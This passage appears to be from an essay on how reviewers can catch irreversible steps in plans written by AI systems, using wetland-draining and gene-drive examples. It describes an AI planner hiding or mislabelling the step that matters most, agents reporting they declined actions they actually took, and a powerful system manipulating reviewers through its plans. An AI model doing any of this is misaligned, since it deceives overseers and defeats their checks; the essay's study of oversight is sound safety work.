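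The argument therefore succeeds only if a plan relies on unfamiliar knowledge, its harm would appear only at full scale, and people can't reach its goal gradually. Yudkowsky's self-copying machines meet all three conditions. The gene drive meets only the condition about scale, and the ministry still has good reasons to postpone it. If a plan meets all three, reviewers should ask whether anyone outside the plan is likely to learn more. If not, they have to accept the risk or reject the plan.

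### A step with the wrong label

People may also pass the point of no return without noticing. To postpone irreversible steps, the ministry puts the steps labelled reversible first. An irreversible step mislabelled as reversible therefore moves earlier in the plan, when the reviewers know less. Suppose the ministry labels draining the wetland reversible because workers can block the drains again. The draining can then begin on the first day, before anyone has counted the mosquitoes. The AI system's original list put the draining after the count, so reordering would have made the mistake worse.

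Some labels are probably wrong, since reviewers often disagree about them. If a plan has ten irreversible steps and reviewers independently miss each one 5% of the time, they will miss at least one step in about 40% of such plans.

This calculation assumes that mistakes happen by chance. If the AI system labels its own steps and has a reason to hide one, it will leave the step that matters most to the reviewers unlabelled, and the average error rate will not reveal the danger. MIRI warns in its list that a system aware of its situation can choose what to show people, so they can't rely on its behaviour to learn what it is hiding. The DeepMind researchers agreed in three of their four comments on this point, though they added in one that tools for examining a model's internal workings could help. Christiano is more hopeful. He thinks researchers can study this kind of deception before it becomes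 dangerous, and that training will select against systems that hide their abilities, because developers reward impressive results.

An AI system's report can also be false without any sign of a plan to deceive. In *AgentAbstain*, agents sometimes took an action and then told the user that they had declined. The ministry therefore has reason not to rely on the planner's labels, whatever it believes about the planner's motives.

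A person or a separate system should label the steps without seeing the planner's own labels. If nobody has established whether a step is reversible, the reviewers should treat it as irreversible until someone undoes it in a test. An engineer could restore a backup on a spare machine, or the ministry could drain and refill one small plot. Testing every step this way would take too long and tire the reviewers, so they should start with the steps that come before the plan's first measurement.

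### Small steps that add up

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn wrote about "the tyranny of small decisions". One of his examples was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. It was the most reliable way to travel in bad weather, but people usually went by car, bus or plane, and the railway stopped carrying passengers. Each traveller could have taken the train next time, but nobody had asked the residents whether they wanted to lose the passenger service altogether.

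Under the strict definition from planning research, a series of reversible steps is always reversible as a whole, because people can undo the last step, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. In practice, an earlier step may become impossible to undo while people are taking later ones.

Postponing an irreversible step may not help if the time for undoing an earlier step runs out in the meantime. Small losses can also accumulate when steps are repeated. If refilling a wetland restores 98% of the plant life it had before the last draining, fifty rounds of draining and refilling will leave about 36% of the original plant life.

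Several steps may also depend on the same means of recovery. Suppose a wetland covers 100 hectares, and plants from the undrained part can recolonise any plot that the ministry refills. The plants need at least 40 undrained hectares to survive. The ministry drains one five-hectare plot a year. After twelve years 40 hectares remain, and the ministry could still restore everything. The thirteenth plot reduces the undrained area to 35 hectares, and the plants die out. A reviewer who looked only at that plot would see no difference between it and the first twelve, all of which could have recovered.

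In 1982, the ecologist William Odum described how Connecticut and Massachusetts had lost nearly half of their coastal marshes. People had converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and nobody had planned the overall loss.

AI agents can take small steps much faster than people can, and checking each step or task separately doesn't count what earlier tasks have used up. The ministry can limit the total, for example to 50 drained hectares, and require a new decision before anyone exceeds it. Reviewers should also compare the current situation with the one at the start of the plan, not with last year's. But a limit can be too high, because people rarely know where the threshold is. If the plants actually needed 60 hectares, the ministry would pass the point of no return when it drained the ninth plot, while still under its limit.

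### When the plan itself discloses something

Moving publication to the end of a plan doesn't postpone disclosure to the people who review the plan. If the island plan includes the strain's design, the ministry's staff learn the design when they read the plan, before anyone has decided whether to publish it. They can't forget it if they reject the plan, and copies may remain in their email and in the records of the company that runs the AI system.

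This disclosure usually reaches only a few people, but Yudkowsky worries about its effect on them. He argues that a system much more intelligent than people could influence them through the text it shows them, so having them read its plans would already be dangerous. If he is right, no review that relies on people reading such a system's plans would be safe, however late the irreversible steps come.

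For less powerful systems, the ministry can reveal a plan in stages. Ngo mentioned training a system to give only a short, general description of its plan. The ministry could start with a description that lists the steps and their expected effects, and let a few specialists see the technical details only if the plan looked promising. Revealing plans in stages would matter even more if the ministry asked for a hundred plans and chose one, because the 99 it rejected might contain just as much dangerous detail.

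However, an outline hides faults as well as dangerous information. It would show that the island plan measures disease too late, but not that the strain's design contains an error. The ministry must therefore decide, for each part of the plan, whether it is more worried about a leak or a missed fault.

Keeping a plan confidential also does little good if anyone else can get the same plan by asking the same AI system. The ministry can't prevent that, but the system's developer can partly prevent it by training the system not to give the dangerous details to people with no good reason to see them.
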